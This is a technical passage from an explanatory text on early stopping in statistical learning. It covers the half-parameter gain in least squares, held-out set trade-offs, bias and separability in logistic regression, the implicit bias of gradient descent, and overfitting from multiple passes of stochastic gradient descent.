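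The saving is small because stopping can only change the error along the direction in which the path approaches θ⋆. By then, training has already fit the noise in the other p − 1 directions. With one parameter there are no other directions, and stopping at the best point saves half of the excess loss. The saving falls to 5% with ten parameters and 0.5% with 100.

The 1995 paper's text mistakenly gives the gain from early stopping as 1/(2n) and equates this with the effect of half a parameter. One parameter accounts for 1/(2n), so half a parameter accounts for 1/(4n), which matches the paper's proof. The paper's later formula for held-out stopping also agrees with 1/(4n), and the 1997 version uses the same proof.

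Even this small gain requires a separate stopping time for each run. A time fixed in advance helps the runs that pass θ⋆ and harms the others. In the mean example with 1,000 draws, a fixed time removes at most 0.4% of the excess loss, while stopping each run at its best time removes about 50%. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024) proved that early stopping helps in linear regression under many step-size schedules, but the benefit may be as small as the 0.4% here.

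### The cost of a held-out set

Examples used to estimate the best stopping time cannot also be used for training. Suppose the learner holds out a share q of the n examples, trains on the rest and keeps the point with the lowest held-out loss. Amari and his co-authors derived the excess loss of this procedure from the geometry of a triangle, but it can also be derived from the line of arrival alone.

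Measure positions along that line from θ⋆, in the direction of travel. Let a be the position of the training optimum and c the position of the held-out optimum, meaning the parameters that minimise the held-out loss. The path stops at c if it gets that far and otherwise ends at a, so it stops at whichever is smaller. Both positions average zero, with variances 1/((1 − q)n) and 1/(qn). By symmetry, the square of the smaller one has the same average as the square of the larger one, so each averages half the sum of the two variances. Adding the p − 1 other directions and halving the total gives

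average excess loss = (2p − 1)/(4(1 − q)n) + 1/(4qn)

For a network with p parameters, the best share of the data to hold out is 1/(1 + √(2p − 1)), which is close to 1/√(2p) when p is large. For 100 parameters, it is 6.6%. Amari and colleagues note that Guyon and Kearns had found the same scaling from worst-case bounds, with a measure of the model's capacity in place of p.

Even when this share, 7% of the examples, is held out, the excess loss is 14% higher than after training on all the examples to the end. Training to the end on the remaining 93% would raise it by 7%, and the other 7% comes from stopping at the wrong point. Holding out 20% raises the excess loss by 27%. Holding out 2% raises it by the same amount, because so few examples give a poor estimate of when to stop.

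The formula also applies to a learner who has already set the examples aside and cannot return them to training. Using them to decide when to stop lowers the excess loss only if the held-out set is larger than the training set. Otherwise the held-out optimum is noisier than the training optimum, and the learner should ignore it. When the number of parameters p is large, even the best split raises the excess loss by a fraction √(2/p), which falls to 1.4% at 10,000 parameters.

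### Where held-out sets stop a linear model

Dodier examined the scatter of stopping points in linear models, for a fixed training set and a fixed start. For any point on the path, the held-out optima that would stop training there lie approximately on a plane, so the probability of stopping near that point depends on how likely the held-out optimum is to fall near the plane. This probability peaks where the plane passes through the true parameters, which is also where the expected loss is lowest. A larger held-out set narrows the peak without moving it. The extra loss from held-out stopping therefore comes from the scatter around the best stopping point.

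In one simulation, Dodier computed a single training path from 20 training examples, then applied early stopping to it with 1,000 different held-out sets of 20 examples each. Training stopped partway for 701 of the sets. For 288, the held-out loss rose immediately, so training never started, and for 11 it never rose.

In Amari's setting, by contrast, half of all runs never stop early, whatever the size of the held-out set, because a and c are equally likely to be the smaller. The two results are compatible because Dodier's counts are for a single training set, whose optimum lay well past the true parameters along the path. If the start is far away, Dodier's formula for the probability of never stopping early also averages one half over training sets.

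### Thirty examples per parameter

Amari and his co-authors tested the theory on a classifier with eight inputs, eight hidden units, four outputs and 108 parameters. A randomly generated "teacher" network of the same design supplied the labels, so the trained network could represent the teacher's function exactly. They compared training to the end on all the data with stopping early using a held-out 20%, 33% or 42% of it, and with near-perfect stopping based on 50,000 further examples. Each result is an average over 128 to 256 trials.

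Above about 30 examples per parameter, or about 3,200 examples, training on all the data until convergence beat early stopping with any of the three held-out splits. Smaller held-out sets did better than larger ones, and the losses followed the formula closely. Below 30 examples per parameter, early stopping with a held-out set improved the network considerably, and the size of the split made little difference. Amari and colleagues nevertheless advise against a simple split when there are no more examples than parameters, because it takes scarce data away from training. They recommend a penalty on the parameters or repeated cross-validation, which rotates the held-out examples.

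With near-perfect stopping, the excess loss fell roughly as 1/√n when examples were scarce and as 1/n when they were plentiful, where n is the number of examples. Müller, Finke and colleagues, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, found the same 1/n decline for small networks with many examples, and a faster decline in the middle range.

The threshold of 30 was observed in one small network and doesn't follow from the theory. It should vary with the distance between the initial parameters and θ⋆.

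### When the start is not far away

Amari and colleagues sketch why stopping early helps below the threshold. The training-set optimum θ̂ lies roughly on a sphere of radius √(p/n) around the population optimum θ⋆. Tangent lines from the starting point touch this sphere along a ring, which bounds a cap facing the start. If θ̂ lies on the cap, training to the end is best; otherwise, stopping early helps.

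When training starts very far away, the cap is half the sphere, which gives the probability of one half. A closer start makes the cap smaller. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a slightly smaller cap contains very little of the surface, and stopping early almost always helps. If training starts inside the sphere, the best choice can be not to train at all.

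The earlier example of 100 means, each equal to 0.5, shows the transition. Training starts at zero, a distance of 5 from the true vector. With ten draws per mean, the sphere has a radius of about 3.2, early stopping helps on nearly every training set, and perfect stopping removes about 29% of the excess loss. With 1,000 draws per mean, the radius is 0.32, early stopping helps on about 74% of training sets, and perfect stopping removes about 1.2% of the excess loss. With still more data, these two percentages approach 50% and 0.5%.

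Having more examples than parameters is therefore not enough for the half-parameter result to hold. In units that make the curvature 1, the squared distance from the start to θ⋆ must be much larger than p²/n.

Early stopping can be very effective when there are not many more examples than parameters. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) analyses training with comparable numbers of examples and parameters, including half, one and two examples per parameter. As in Ali and colleagues' simulation, early stopping performed very close to ridge regression with the best penalty, which no algorithm can beat if the noise and the true parameters are normally distributed.

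### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch for Early Stopping*, Cataltepe, Abu-Mostafa and Magdon-Ismail (1999) assumed instead that all models with the same training loss are equally probable. They reached a harsher conclusion, that stopping at any fixed training loss above the minimum raises the expected loss on average. The result is exact for general linear models and holds in large samples for nonlinear ones. Çataltepe (1998), in *Incorporating Input Information into Learning and Augmented Objective Functions*, presents the equal-probability assumption as describing a learner whose only information is the training set.

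For a linear model with ample data, early stopping gains almost nothing because the training loss is symmetric about θ̂. Models with the same training loss form an ellipsoid centred on θ̂, so every possible target has an equally likely mirror image on the other side. In the mean example, suppose the draws average 0.8 and the true mean is either 0.5 or 1.1, with equal probability. Training to the end gives an excess loss of 0.09 in both cases. Stopping at 0.7 gives 0.04 if the true mean is 0.5 and 0.16 if it is 1.1, for an average of 0.10.

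This is consistent with the least-squares theorem that a late enough stop helps on average for every target, because how late the stop must be depends on how far the target is from the start. If all curvatures are equal and V is the total variance of θ̂, stopping a distance e short of a distant θ̂ helps on average only if the target is within about 2V/e of the start. A uniform prior over an unbounded space puts practically all targets farther away than that, so any fixed amount of early stopping does harm.

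The result therefore depends on whether the uniform prior is reasonable. This prior is a strong assumption for a neural network, because it makes enormous weights as plausible as moderate ones. If targets near the starting point are more likely, the symmetry fails and early stopping can help. The 1998 technical-report version of *No Free Lunch for Early Stopping* also shows that regularisation methods, such as ridge regression, are equivalent to early stopping with a suitable non-uniform prior.

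Other information can justify stopping. Çataltepe estimated the error on new data using known invariances of the target, such as a mirror image belonging to the same class as the original. Stopping based on that estimate gave better models than minimising the training loss. A held-out set also provides extra information, but it leaves fewer examples for training.

### Surplus hidden units

The assumption of positive curvature in every direction fails if a network has more hidden units than it needs. A surplus unit whose output weight is zero has no effect on the predictions, so its input weights can take any value. The expected loss is flat along those directions, θ⋆ is not a single point, and the normal approximation for θ̂ no longer holds.

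Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, tested this case in response to Amari's theory. The network had one input, two hidden units and one output, and was trained on 100 examples. For each training set, Fukumizu tried 30 initialisations and kept the run with the lowest final training loss, to limit the influence of poor local minima. When the target needed both hidden units, the average expected loss did not rise meaningfully late in training. When the target was the constant zero, which needs no hidden units, the expected loss fell and then clearly rose. The network had seven parameters and about 14 examples per parameter in both cases, so the ratio of examples to parameters alone cannot determine whether early stopping helps.

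Fukumizu then proved the effect for linear networks with one hidden layer. At the training optimum, the surplus units fit the largest components of the noise. Partway through training, the network has already learned the real relation, but the surplus units have not yet aligned with those components, so they fit less of the noise. In Fukumizu's approximation, the excess loss and the reduction from early stopping both shrink as 1/n, so the reduction need not become negligible relative to the excess loss as the data grow.

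### Present-day networks

Large networks seldom meet the conditions for the half-parameter result. A network with a million parameters would need 30 million training examples to match the ratio in the 1995 simulations, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Large networks also tend to have surplus units, which make the loss flat or nearly flat in some directions. Along a nearly flat direction, the noise in θ̂ can exceed the distance from the start to θ⋆, and the start is then too close to θ⋆ for the theory to apply.

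Real data also rarely come from a distribution the network can represent exactly, but this matters less. With a single population optimum and enough data, the training path still approaches the training-set optimum along a line, and perfect stopping still saves only half the excess loss due to noise along that line. Rescaling no longer makes the noise the same in every direction, so the saving may be more or less than half a parameter's worth.

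The theory also requires that the training optimum exists and lies near θ⋆. If a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, the logistic loss has no finite minimiser, and the parameters grow as long as training continues.

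## Logistic regression: a training optimum that is too large or infinite

In least squares, the training optimum matches the population optimum on average, and stopping early helps only because the training optimum varies from one training set to another. In logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, the training optimum also tends to be too far from zero, and this bias grows with the number of parameters per example. If the model can separate the two classes in the training set perfectly, the optimum is at infinity.

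The model assigns the label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−x·θ)). Here x·θ is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a 1 to the probability of a 0. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 1.39 to 80%. The loss is again minus the log-probability of the observed label. Doubling θ makes every prediction more confident but changes no predicted label, because the sign of x·θ stays the same.

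### One parameter and twenty examples

The smallest case has no inputs, only an intercept. Each of n labels is 1 with probability π, and the training optimum is the log-odds of the observed fraction of ones. Take π = 0.8 and n = 20, so that the true log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. The observed fraction is an unbiased estimate of 0.8, but the log-odds curve upwards above one half. A fraction of 0.9 gives 2.20 and a fraction of 0.7 gives 0.85, and the average of those two is 1.52. Di Caterina and Kosmidis (2017), in *Location-adjusted Wald statistics for scalar parameters*, give the leading term of the bias, which equals

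(2π − 1)/(2nπ(1 − π))

In the example, the bias is 0.09. It is positive when π is above one half and negative when π is below, so it pushes the estimate away from zero in both cases. The bias is small compared with the scatter of the estimate, about 0.56. With 200 examples, the bias falls to 0.009 and the scatter to 0.18, consistent with the usual rates of 1/n and 1/√n.

Strictly speaking, the average of the training optimum does not exist, because with probability 0.8²⁰, about 1.2%, all twenty labels are 1 and the optimum is infinite. Over the remaining training sets the average is 1.47, so the formula describes those well. The expected loss at an infinite optimum is infinite, because the model predicts 1 with certainty and is wrong a fifth of the time. The average excess loss of the training optimum is therefore infinite, whereas that of gradient descent stopped after any fixed number of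 steps is finite. With 200 examples, the chance of an infinite optimum is about 4 in 10²⁰, which is negligible in practice.

### Firth's correction

In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed removing the bias by changing the training loss instead of adjusting the estimate afterwards. The method adds a term to the log-likelihood, half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how much the data reveal about the parameters. In the intercept model that matrix is the single number nπ(1 − π), and the extra term has the same effect as adding half an example with each label. With k ones among n labels, the corrected estimate is

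ln((k + ½)/(n − k + ½))

For π = 0.8 and n = 20, its average is 1.389, and the true value is 1.386. When all twenty labels are 1, it gives 3.7 instead of infinity.

Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, proved that the corrected estimate is always finite if no input is a linear combination of the others. As any parameter goes to infinity, the determinant falls to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity, which outweighs any gain in fit. They also proved that the correction moves the fitted probabilities towards one half. However, because the corrected estimate is always finite, the usual confidence intervals around it are certain not to contain the true parameters if those are large enough.

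Their example rates basketball teams from 262 games early in the 2014–15 NBA season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The training optimum for the 76ers' rating is minus infinity, but a standard routine in the statistical software R returned −19.24, with a standard error of 845 and no warning. That rating is only the point where the routine stopped. Taken at face value, the rating and its standard error gave no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17.

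In least squares, shrinking the training optimum lowered the variance but added some bias. In logistic regression, a little shrinkage can lower both, because the training optimum is too far from zero on average. This bias also occurs in larger samples. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (2016) tested a rule of thumb from medical statistics that there should be ten events (cases of the outcome under study) per input variable. In its simulations, the coefficients were too extreme on average, more so for strong effects, and some bias remained even at 150 events per variable. Firth's correction was close to unbiased throughout.

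### Five examples per parameter

When the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, the bias no longer vanishes as the amount of data grows. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 independent normal inputs and labels from a true logistic model. The true log-odds had a variance of 5, so about 95% of the true probabilities lay between 1% and 99%. When plotted against the true coefficients, the fitted coefficients scattered around a line of slope about 1.5, compared with the slope of 1 expected from an unbiased training optimum.

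Their theory describes the limit in which the numbers of examples and parameters grow in a fixed ratio. Each fitted coefficient then behaves like

θ̂ⱼ ≈ α·θ⋆ⱼ + σ·(standard normal noise)

The inflation factor α and the noise level σ solve a system of three equations that depends only on p/n and the variance of the true log-odds. In this problem, α is 1.499 at five examples per parameter and 1.168 at ten, and it tends to 1 as p/n goes to zero. At five examples per parameter, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.75, while the classical large-sample formula predicts 2.66. The result does not seem to require normally distributed inputs, since the same slope appeared with simulated genetic data, whose inputs took only three values.

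For a new example, the predicted log-odds are then 1.5 times the true log-odds, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 2.1. If the true probability is 80%, the prediction is centred on 89%, and about a third of the time it is below 49% or above 99%.

The same limit gives the excess loss, which is well above the classical approximation of p/(2n).

| | Ten examples per parameter | Five examples per parameter |
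|---|---|---|
| Inflation factor α | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Excess loss, classical approximation | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Excess loss in the limit of Sur and Candès | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The lowest achievable expected loss in this problem is 0.43, and a model that always answers 50% has an expected loss of 0.69. At five examples per parameter, the training optimum has an expected loss of 0.68, so by this measure it is barely better than always answering 50%. But its predicted labels are wrong for only about 26% of new examples, compared with 21% at the population optimum and 50% for guessing.

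Much of the harm thus comes from the coefficients being too large. Dividing them all by 1.5 removes the location bias and lowers the expected loss from 0.68 to 0.57 without changing any predicted label. Multiplying the original coefficients by about 0.38, the best single factor, lowers the loss to 0.52. As in least squares, the coefficients that predict best are smaller than the unbiased ones, because the estimates contain noise as well as bias.

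### Too few examples for a finite optimum

The inflation factor grows without limit as p/n approaches a threshold, and beyond it the training optimum is no longer finite. Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that the optimum is finite only if the classes overlap, meaning that no flat boundary separates all the ones from all the zeros, even when examples are allowed to lie on the boundary.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when to expect the classes to overlap if the inputs are normal. If the labels are coin tosses unrelated to the inputs, the threshold is p/n = 1/2, so a large data set is almost certainly separable with fewer than two examples per parameter and almost certainly not with more. If the labels are still unrelated to the inputs but 90% of them are the same, the threshold drops to 0.255. In simulations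 with 4,000 examples, every run with p/n below 0.24 had a finite optimum and no run above 0.28 did.

A real relation between inputs and labels also lowers the threshold, because it makes the classes easier to separate, so the training optimum becomes infinite at fewer parameters per example. For the signal in the previous example, their formula puts the threshold at about 0.33, or three examples per parameter. As *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out, there is no inflation factor to divide by beyond the threshold, so the optimum can't be corrected by rescaling.

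### Where gradient descent goes on separable data

If some direction in parameter space separates the classes, moving further along it lowers the loss on every training example. The training loss approaches zero, but no finite θ attains it, so gradient descent never reaches a minimum. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the length of the parameter vector grows like the logarithm of the number of steps t, while the training loss falls like 1/t.

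The intercept model with twenty identical labels is the one-dimensional case. Starting from zero, gradient flow satisfies θ + exp(θ) = t + 1. If the true probability is still 0.8, the run looks like this:

| Time | θ | Training loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4.4 | 1.39 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.107 | 0.543 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.010 | 0.924 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.001 | 1.38 |
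| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 2.76 |

The path crosses the population optimum at time 4.4. After that the expected loss rises, eventually by about 0.2 for each unit of θ, because a fifth of new labels are zeros and each has a loss of roughly θ. The expected loss has no upper limit, but it grows logarithmically with time. At time 1,000,000 it is only 2.76, so overshooting the optimum in a real run increases the loss by a limited amount.

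With several inputs, the direction of the parameter vector matters as well as its length. Late in training, each example's weight in the gradient is proportional to exp(−m), where m is the length of the parameter vector times the example's distance from the decision boundary. Suppose one example is at distance 1 and another at distance 2. When the length is 10, the nearer example has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight. Eventually only the nearest examples, known as support vectors, have any noticeable influence. The parameter vector then approaches the maximum-margin direction, which makes the distance from the boundary to the nearest example as large as possible.

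Gradient descent approaches this limit extremely slowly. The remaining difference in direction shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge* (2023) proved the same limit for any constant step size, including steps so large that the training loss oscillates along the way. Other optimisers can have different limits, and Soudry and colleagues mention Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, as an example.

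Soudry and colleagues take this as a reason to continue training. The margin can keep improving after the training loss is tiny, even while the held-out loss rises. A few misclassified held-out examples are enough to cause this rise, because the loss on each grows in proportion to the length of the parameter vector. A rising held-out loss is therefore weak evidence that the predicted labels are getting worse. But the argument for continuing also depends on the maximum-margin direction being better than the directions the path passes through earlier. This is doubtful if some training labels are wrong, because a maximum-margin classifier fits those too.

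### Stopping at the training loss of the true parameters

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies models with at least as many parameters as examples, where the training set is always separable. The inputs are normally distributed, and the labels follow a logistic model with true parameters θ⋆ and a constant amount of noise, so the population is not separable.

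Their main stopping rule ends training at the first step where the training loss is no higher than that of θ⋆. Paik and colleagues' proof of their inequality shows why this is a sensible place to stop. For a convex, smooth loss and small enough steps, any step that ends at a training loss above that of θ⋆ brings the parameters closer to θ⋆. Stopping sooner would give up guaranteed progress, and after that point progress is no longer guaranteed. At the step before the stop, the parameters are no farther from θ⋆ than they were at zero, so their norm is at most twice that of θ⋆. In the run with twenty identical labels, the rule stops training at exactly θ = 1.39.

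No learner could apply this rule, because it requires knowing the training loss of θ⋆, the parameters that training is supposed to find. The training loss of θ⋆ equals, on average, the lowest achievable expected loss, so the rule roughly means stopping when the training loss falls to the level of the unavoidable noise, which is usually unknown too. Wu and colleagues present their results as a guarantee for a perfectly tuned stopping time.

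With such a stopping time, the excess loss goes to zero as the number of examples grows, for every problem in the paper's setting. If θ⋆ is infinitely long, the stopping rule has to use the training loss of a truncated version of θ⋆. The predicted probabilities also approach the true ones, so the model is calibrated in the paper's sense. If training continues forever, the expected loss grows without bound, and the calibration error, the mean squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, stays above a positive constant.

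They illustrate this with a simulation of 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions. The variance of the i-th input was 1/i², the first 100 true coefficients were 1, and the rest were zero. The excess loss and excess error rate were both small at a well-chosen stopping time and grew as gradient descent began to fit every label.

A ridge penalty gives similar protection. Wu and colleagues show that if the penalty is matched to the training time, the early-stopped and ridge solutions point in directions at most 45 degrees apart, and the length of one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the other. These bounds are loose, but they hold for any smooth convex loss at every stopping time. Late in training on separable data, the directions converge, but the distance between the two solutions can shrink to zero or grow without limit, depending on the support vectors.

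### Class labels suffer less than probabilities

In the setting Wu and colleagues study, the excess error rate is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so a model with near-optimal loss also has a near-optimal error rate. But a model can predict labels well and still give very poor probabilities, because its loss can grow without bound as the weight vector gets longer, even though the predicted labels stay the same.

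Training to the end can also harm the predicted labels, which depend on the direction of the parameter vector and not on its length. This has been proved for a class of problems with n training examples, slightly more than n log n dimensions and only a few relevant directions. In these problems, the excess error rate of any linear classifier that fits all the training labels shrinks no faster than 1/√(log n). Halving this bound requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The number of examples such a classifier needs therefore grows exponentially as the target excess error shrinks, while a well-stopped run needs only polynomially many.

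Buna and colleagues extended the comparison to the model behind their simulation with flipped labels. The inputs form two normal clouds, one per class, and each label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half. No linear logistic model reproduces the resulting label probabilities exactly. Their stopping rule uses the length of the parameter vector instead of the loss. Training ends when the parameter vector first becomes four times as long as Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the centre of one cloud and Σ is the covariance of the inputs within it. The vector Σ⁻¹μ gives the lowest possible error rate, and the population optimum of the logistic loss points in the same direction and is at most twice as long. When training stops, the training loss is no higher than at the population optimum, and the parameter vector has not grown too long.

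This rule needs only one number, but that number also depends on the unknown distribution, and Buna and colleagues describe their stopping time as an existence result. They prove that the excess error of the stopped run shrinks at the best worst-case rate any method can achieve, which is n^(−2/3) if the eigenvalues of Σ fall like 1/i². For the same decay and a sufficiently concentrated signal, Wu and colleagues obtained n^(−2/3), up to logarithms, but their rate is for the excess loss. Taking the square root to convert this into an error rate gives only n^(−1/3).

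For classifiers that fit every label, Buna and colleagues found a lower bound of order 1/log n when the dimension is about n log n, without assuming that only a few directions matter. Going from a thousand examples to a million halves this bound and divides the rate of the stopped run by 100. Neither result gives the constants, so they show how the gap grows with the data but not its size for a given training set. The lower bound weakens as the number of dimensions per example increases, so it does not rule out models that fit every label and still classify well.

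Judging by the log of Erkek and colleagues, the right measurement for deciding when to stop training depends on whether the labels or the probabilities matter. If only the labels matter, stopping at the lowest held-out loss can end training too soon. If someone will act on the probabilities, as a doctor might with a predicted risk, held-out accuracy is not enough, because the probabilities can get worse without lowering it.

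## Convex problems where a second pass over the data ruins the model

Gradient descent computes every step from all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent uses a single example or a small batch, so each step takes far less computation. Unlike gradient descent, it moves towards the population optimum on its first pass over the data, and only later passes move it towards the training optimum. In some convex problems, the second pass is enough to ruin a model that was nearly optimal after the first, but in some least-squares problems, reaching the best model takes many passes.

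### Why the first pass is different

With one example zₜ per step, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ; zₜ)

During the first pass, zₜ is a fresh draw from the distribution P and has had no influence on θₜ. The slope ∇ℓ(θₜ; zₜ), averaged over the possible values of zₜ, therefore equals ∇L(θₜ), the slope of the expected loss. Each step is noisy, but on average it follows ∇L(θₜ), even though the learner cannot compute it.

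Suppose that in the mean example the true mean is 0.5, training starts at zero with η = 0.05, and the first draw is 0.8. The first step takes θ to 0.08. A fresh draw would now move θ towards 0.5 on average, but reusing the first draw would move it towards 0.8 again.

A short calculation turns this into a guarantee. Assume that the loss is convex, that its slope is never steeper than 1, and that θ⋆ lies within a distance of 1 from the start. Writing gₜ for the slope on example zₜ, one step changes the squared distance to θ⋆ as follows:

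‖θₜ₊₁ − θ⋆‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ⋆‖² − 2η(θₜ − θ⋆)·gₜ + η²

Because zₜ is fresh, averaging replaces gₜ with ∇L(θₜ). Convexity then makes the product (θₜ − θ⋆)·∇L(θₜ) at least as large as the excess loss at θₜ. Each step thus reduces the average squared distance by at least 2η times the excess loss, less η². The total reduction cannot exceed 1, so over n steps the excess loss averages at most

1/(2ηn) + η/2

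The best step size is 1/√n, which gives a bound of 1/√n. By convexity, the bound also holds for the average of the parameter vectors along the run. With 10,000 examples, one pass with a step size of 0.01 gives an average excess loss of at most 0.01, however many parameters the model has. No method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor for this class of problems.

This argument doesn't depend on the training loss, which can stay high. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, construct a problem where one pass at this step size leaves the training loss a constant amount above its minimum. The parameters move in a direction that increases the loss on at least a sixteenth of the training examples but almost never on new ones. The model therefore does worse on the training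 examples than on new ones.

From the second pass on, the parameters depend on every example. The average of gₜ given θₜ is therefore no longer ∇L(θₜ), and the proof fails because it needs that equality. Averaged over the training set, the steps now follow the slope of the training loss. Minimizing the training loss need not conflict with minimizing the population loss. In the mean example, steps of size 1/(2t) make θ the running average of the draws, so the first and second passes both end exactly at x̄. More passes are dangerous if the training optimum is a poor model.

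### A convex problem with a bad training optimum

*Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) gives a simple example. It uses a list of 2^(d/6) unit vectors in d dimensions, any two of them at least 60 degrees apart, which is possible when d is large. Each data point marks a random subset of the list, including each vector independently with probability one half. Its loss at θ is the larger of 1/2 and the largest inner product of θ with a marked vector. This loss is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, and its slope is at most 1.

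At a vector on the list, the loss is 1 if the example marks that vector and 1/2 otherwise. The loss at the origin is 1/2 for every example, so the lowest possible expected loss is 1/2.

With d = 60 the list has 1,024 vectors. Each has a 1/1,024 chance of being left unmarked by all ten training examples, so the probability that at least one is unmarked is about 63%. An unmarked vector has a training loss of 1/2, which makes it a training optimum. But a new example marks it with probability 1/2, so its expected loss is 3/4. Feldman proves that an unmarked vector exists with probability above 1/2 whenever the number of training examples, n, is at most d/6.

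Convexity doesn't help, because the list grows exponentially with the dimension and one of its vectors is likely to look perfect by luck. A smooth version of the loss has the same defect, with an excess loss of 1/128 instead of 1/4. Penalising the sum of the absolute parameter values doesn't help either, but penalising the squared length with a weight of about 1/√n reduces the excess loss to order 1/√n.

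With enough data, every training optimum has an excess loss of at most ε. Feldman's lower bound on the number of examples this takes is of order d/ε + 1/ε², and Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* that this many are also enough, up to logarithmic factors. If d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore constants, one pass of stochastic gradient descent needs 10,000 examples, while the guarantee for every training optimum needs about a million. The usual way to get such a guarantee is to make the training loss accurate to within 0.01 at every θ at once, which needs about 100 million. All these figures assume a limit on the slope of the loss. If only its range is limited, Feldman shows that no number of examples is enough, even in two dimensions.

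Feldman acknowledges that his example also has a good training optimum, at the origin. He left open whether there is a problem of similar dimension whose only training optimum is bad. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed one with six parameters per training example. Some of the parameters fit random noise attached to each example, so their values at the minimum record which examples are in the training set. Another convex term lowers the training loss if the remaining parameters move towards a vector that none of those examples marks. With probability at least one half, the only training optimum has an excess loss that does not shrink as n grows.

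In this problem, every θ whose training loss is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum is also bad, whereas every convex problem of this class has a good θ within about 1/√n of the minimum. For 10,000 examples, these margins are 0.000001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. An optimiser that gets the training loss within the first margin is certain to overfit, so any successful method has to stop before that point or add a penalty.

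### What happens after two passes

Stochastic gradient descent would not fail on Feldman's problem, because it can start at the origin and never move. Vansover-Hager and colleagues added a term that pushes the algorithm towards a bad vector. They studied what happens when a run with the best step size for one pass continues beyond that pass. In their setting, the loss is convex with a limited slope but may have kinks, the parameters stay within a distance of 1 from the origin, and the step size is fixed. Each pass uses every example once, in either the same order or a new one.

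From the end of the second pass, and for up to n passes, the worst-case excess loss after T steps in total is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T

until it reaches a constant. The first term shrinks as training covers more ground, as it did for one pass. The second has grown from about η to η√T. At the step size 1/√n, that is a jump from 1/√n to a constant, so one additional pass can wipe out everything the guarantee promised.

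The loss in their proof is the sum of a Feldman-type term and a steering term. During the first pass the parameters stay close to zero, but their tiny movements add up to an encoding of the whole training set by the start of the second pass. The steering term then moves the parameters towards a vector that no training example marks, one coordinate per step. No training example penalizes this movement, although half of all new examples would. Since n perpendicular steps of length η cover a distance of η√n, steps of length 1/√n can cross the whole allowed region in one pass.

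The same trick cannot work during the first pass, because any vector the parameters move toward will still be evaluated on examples that were not used to choose it. The loss function is the same fixed convex function in every pass, and the parameters store the information about the training set.

A smaller step size limits the damage. For a total of T steps the best choice is about T^(−3/4), which makes the worst-case excess loss of order T^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples, and again ignoring constants, the rates are:

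| Passes | Step size | Worst-case excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | of order 1 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

Even with the best step size for two passes, the guarantee is about eight times worse than after one pass. Getting the guarantee back to 0.01 takes 10,000 passes.

Drawing examples at random with replacement only delays the problem. The same rate applies after about n log n steps, by which time the run has probably used every example. Full gradient descent has no safe first pass, because its first step already uses the whole training set. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) is one of several papers that construct problems where gradient descent reaches a bad optimum in this way. Burla and Livni showed that the excess loss of gradient descent can reach a constant once the step size times the number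 of steps is about n^(3/2), or a million for 10,000 examples. Stopping when this product is only √n, or 100, with small enough steps, keeps the excess loss near 0.01.

### How far the result reaches

These are worst cases, and the theorem proves only that such a problem exists. The constructed problem has about 512 parameters per example and a loss designed to turn a record of the training set into a bad direction. In the core of the construction, zero is already a population optimum, so training can only make the model worse.

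For runs of 34 passes or more, the proof guarantees an excess loss of only about 1/24,000, however large the number of examples n. This exceeds 1/√n only when n is above about 570 million. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for good constants, and the real damage may be larger, but the theorem does not establish a visible loss at n = 10,000.

The known proof depends on kinks in the loss. If a convex loss is smooth and the steps are small, a gradient step never moves two parameter vectors further apart, so replacing one training example has a limited effect on the final model. Earlier stability results, which Vansover-Hager and colleagues cite, turn this into a bound of order ηT/n on the gap between training loss and expected loss. After two passes with steps of 0.01 on 10,000 examples, that is about 0.02. At a kink, two nearby vectors can have very different gradients and move apart, which adds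 a term of order η√T to the bound, here about 1.4. A second pass can be disastrous for a loss with kinks and nearly harmless for a smooth one, even though smooth losses can also have bad training optima. For smooth losses with positive curvature, *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) gives bounds that also depend on the shape of the gradient noise.

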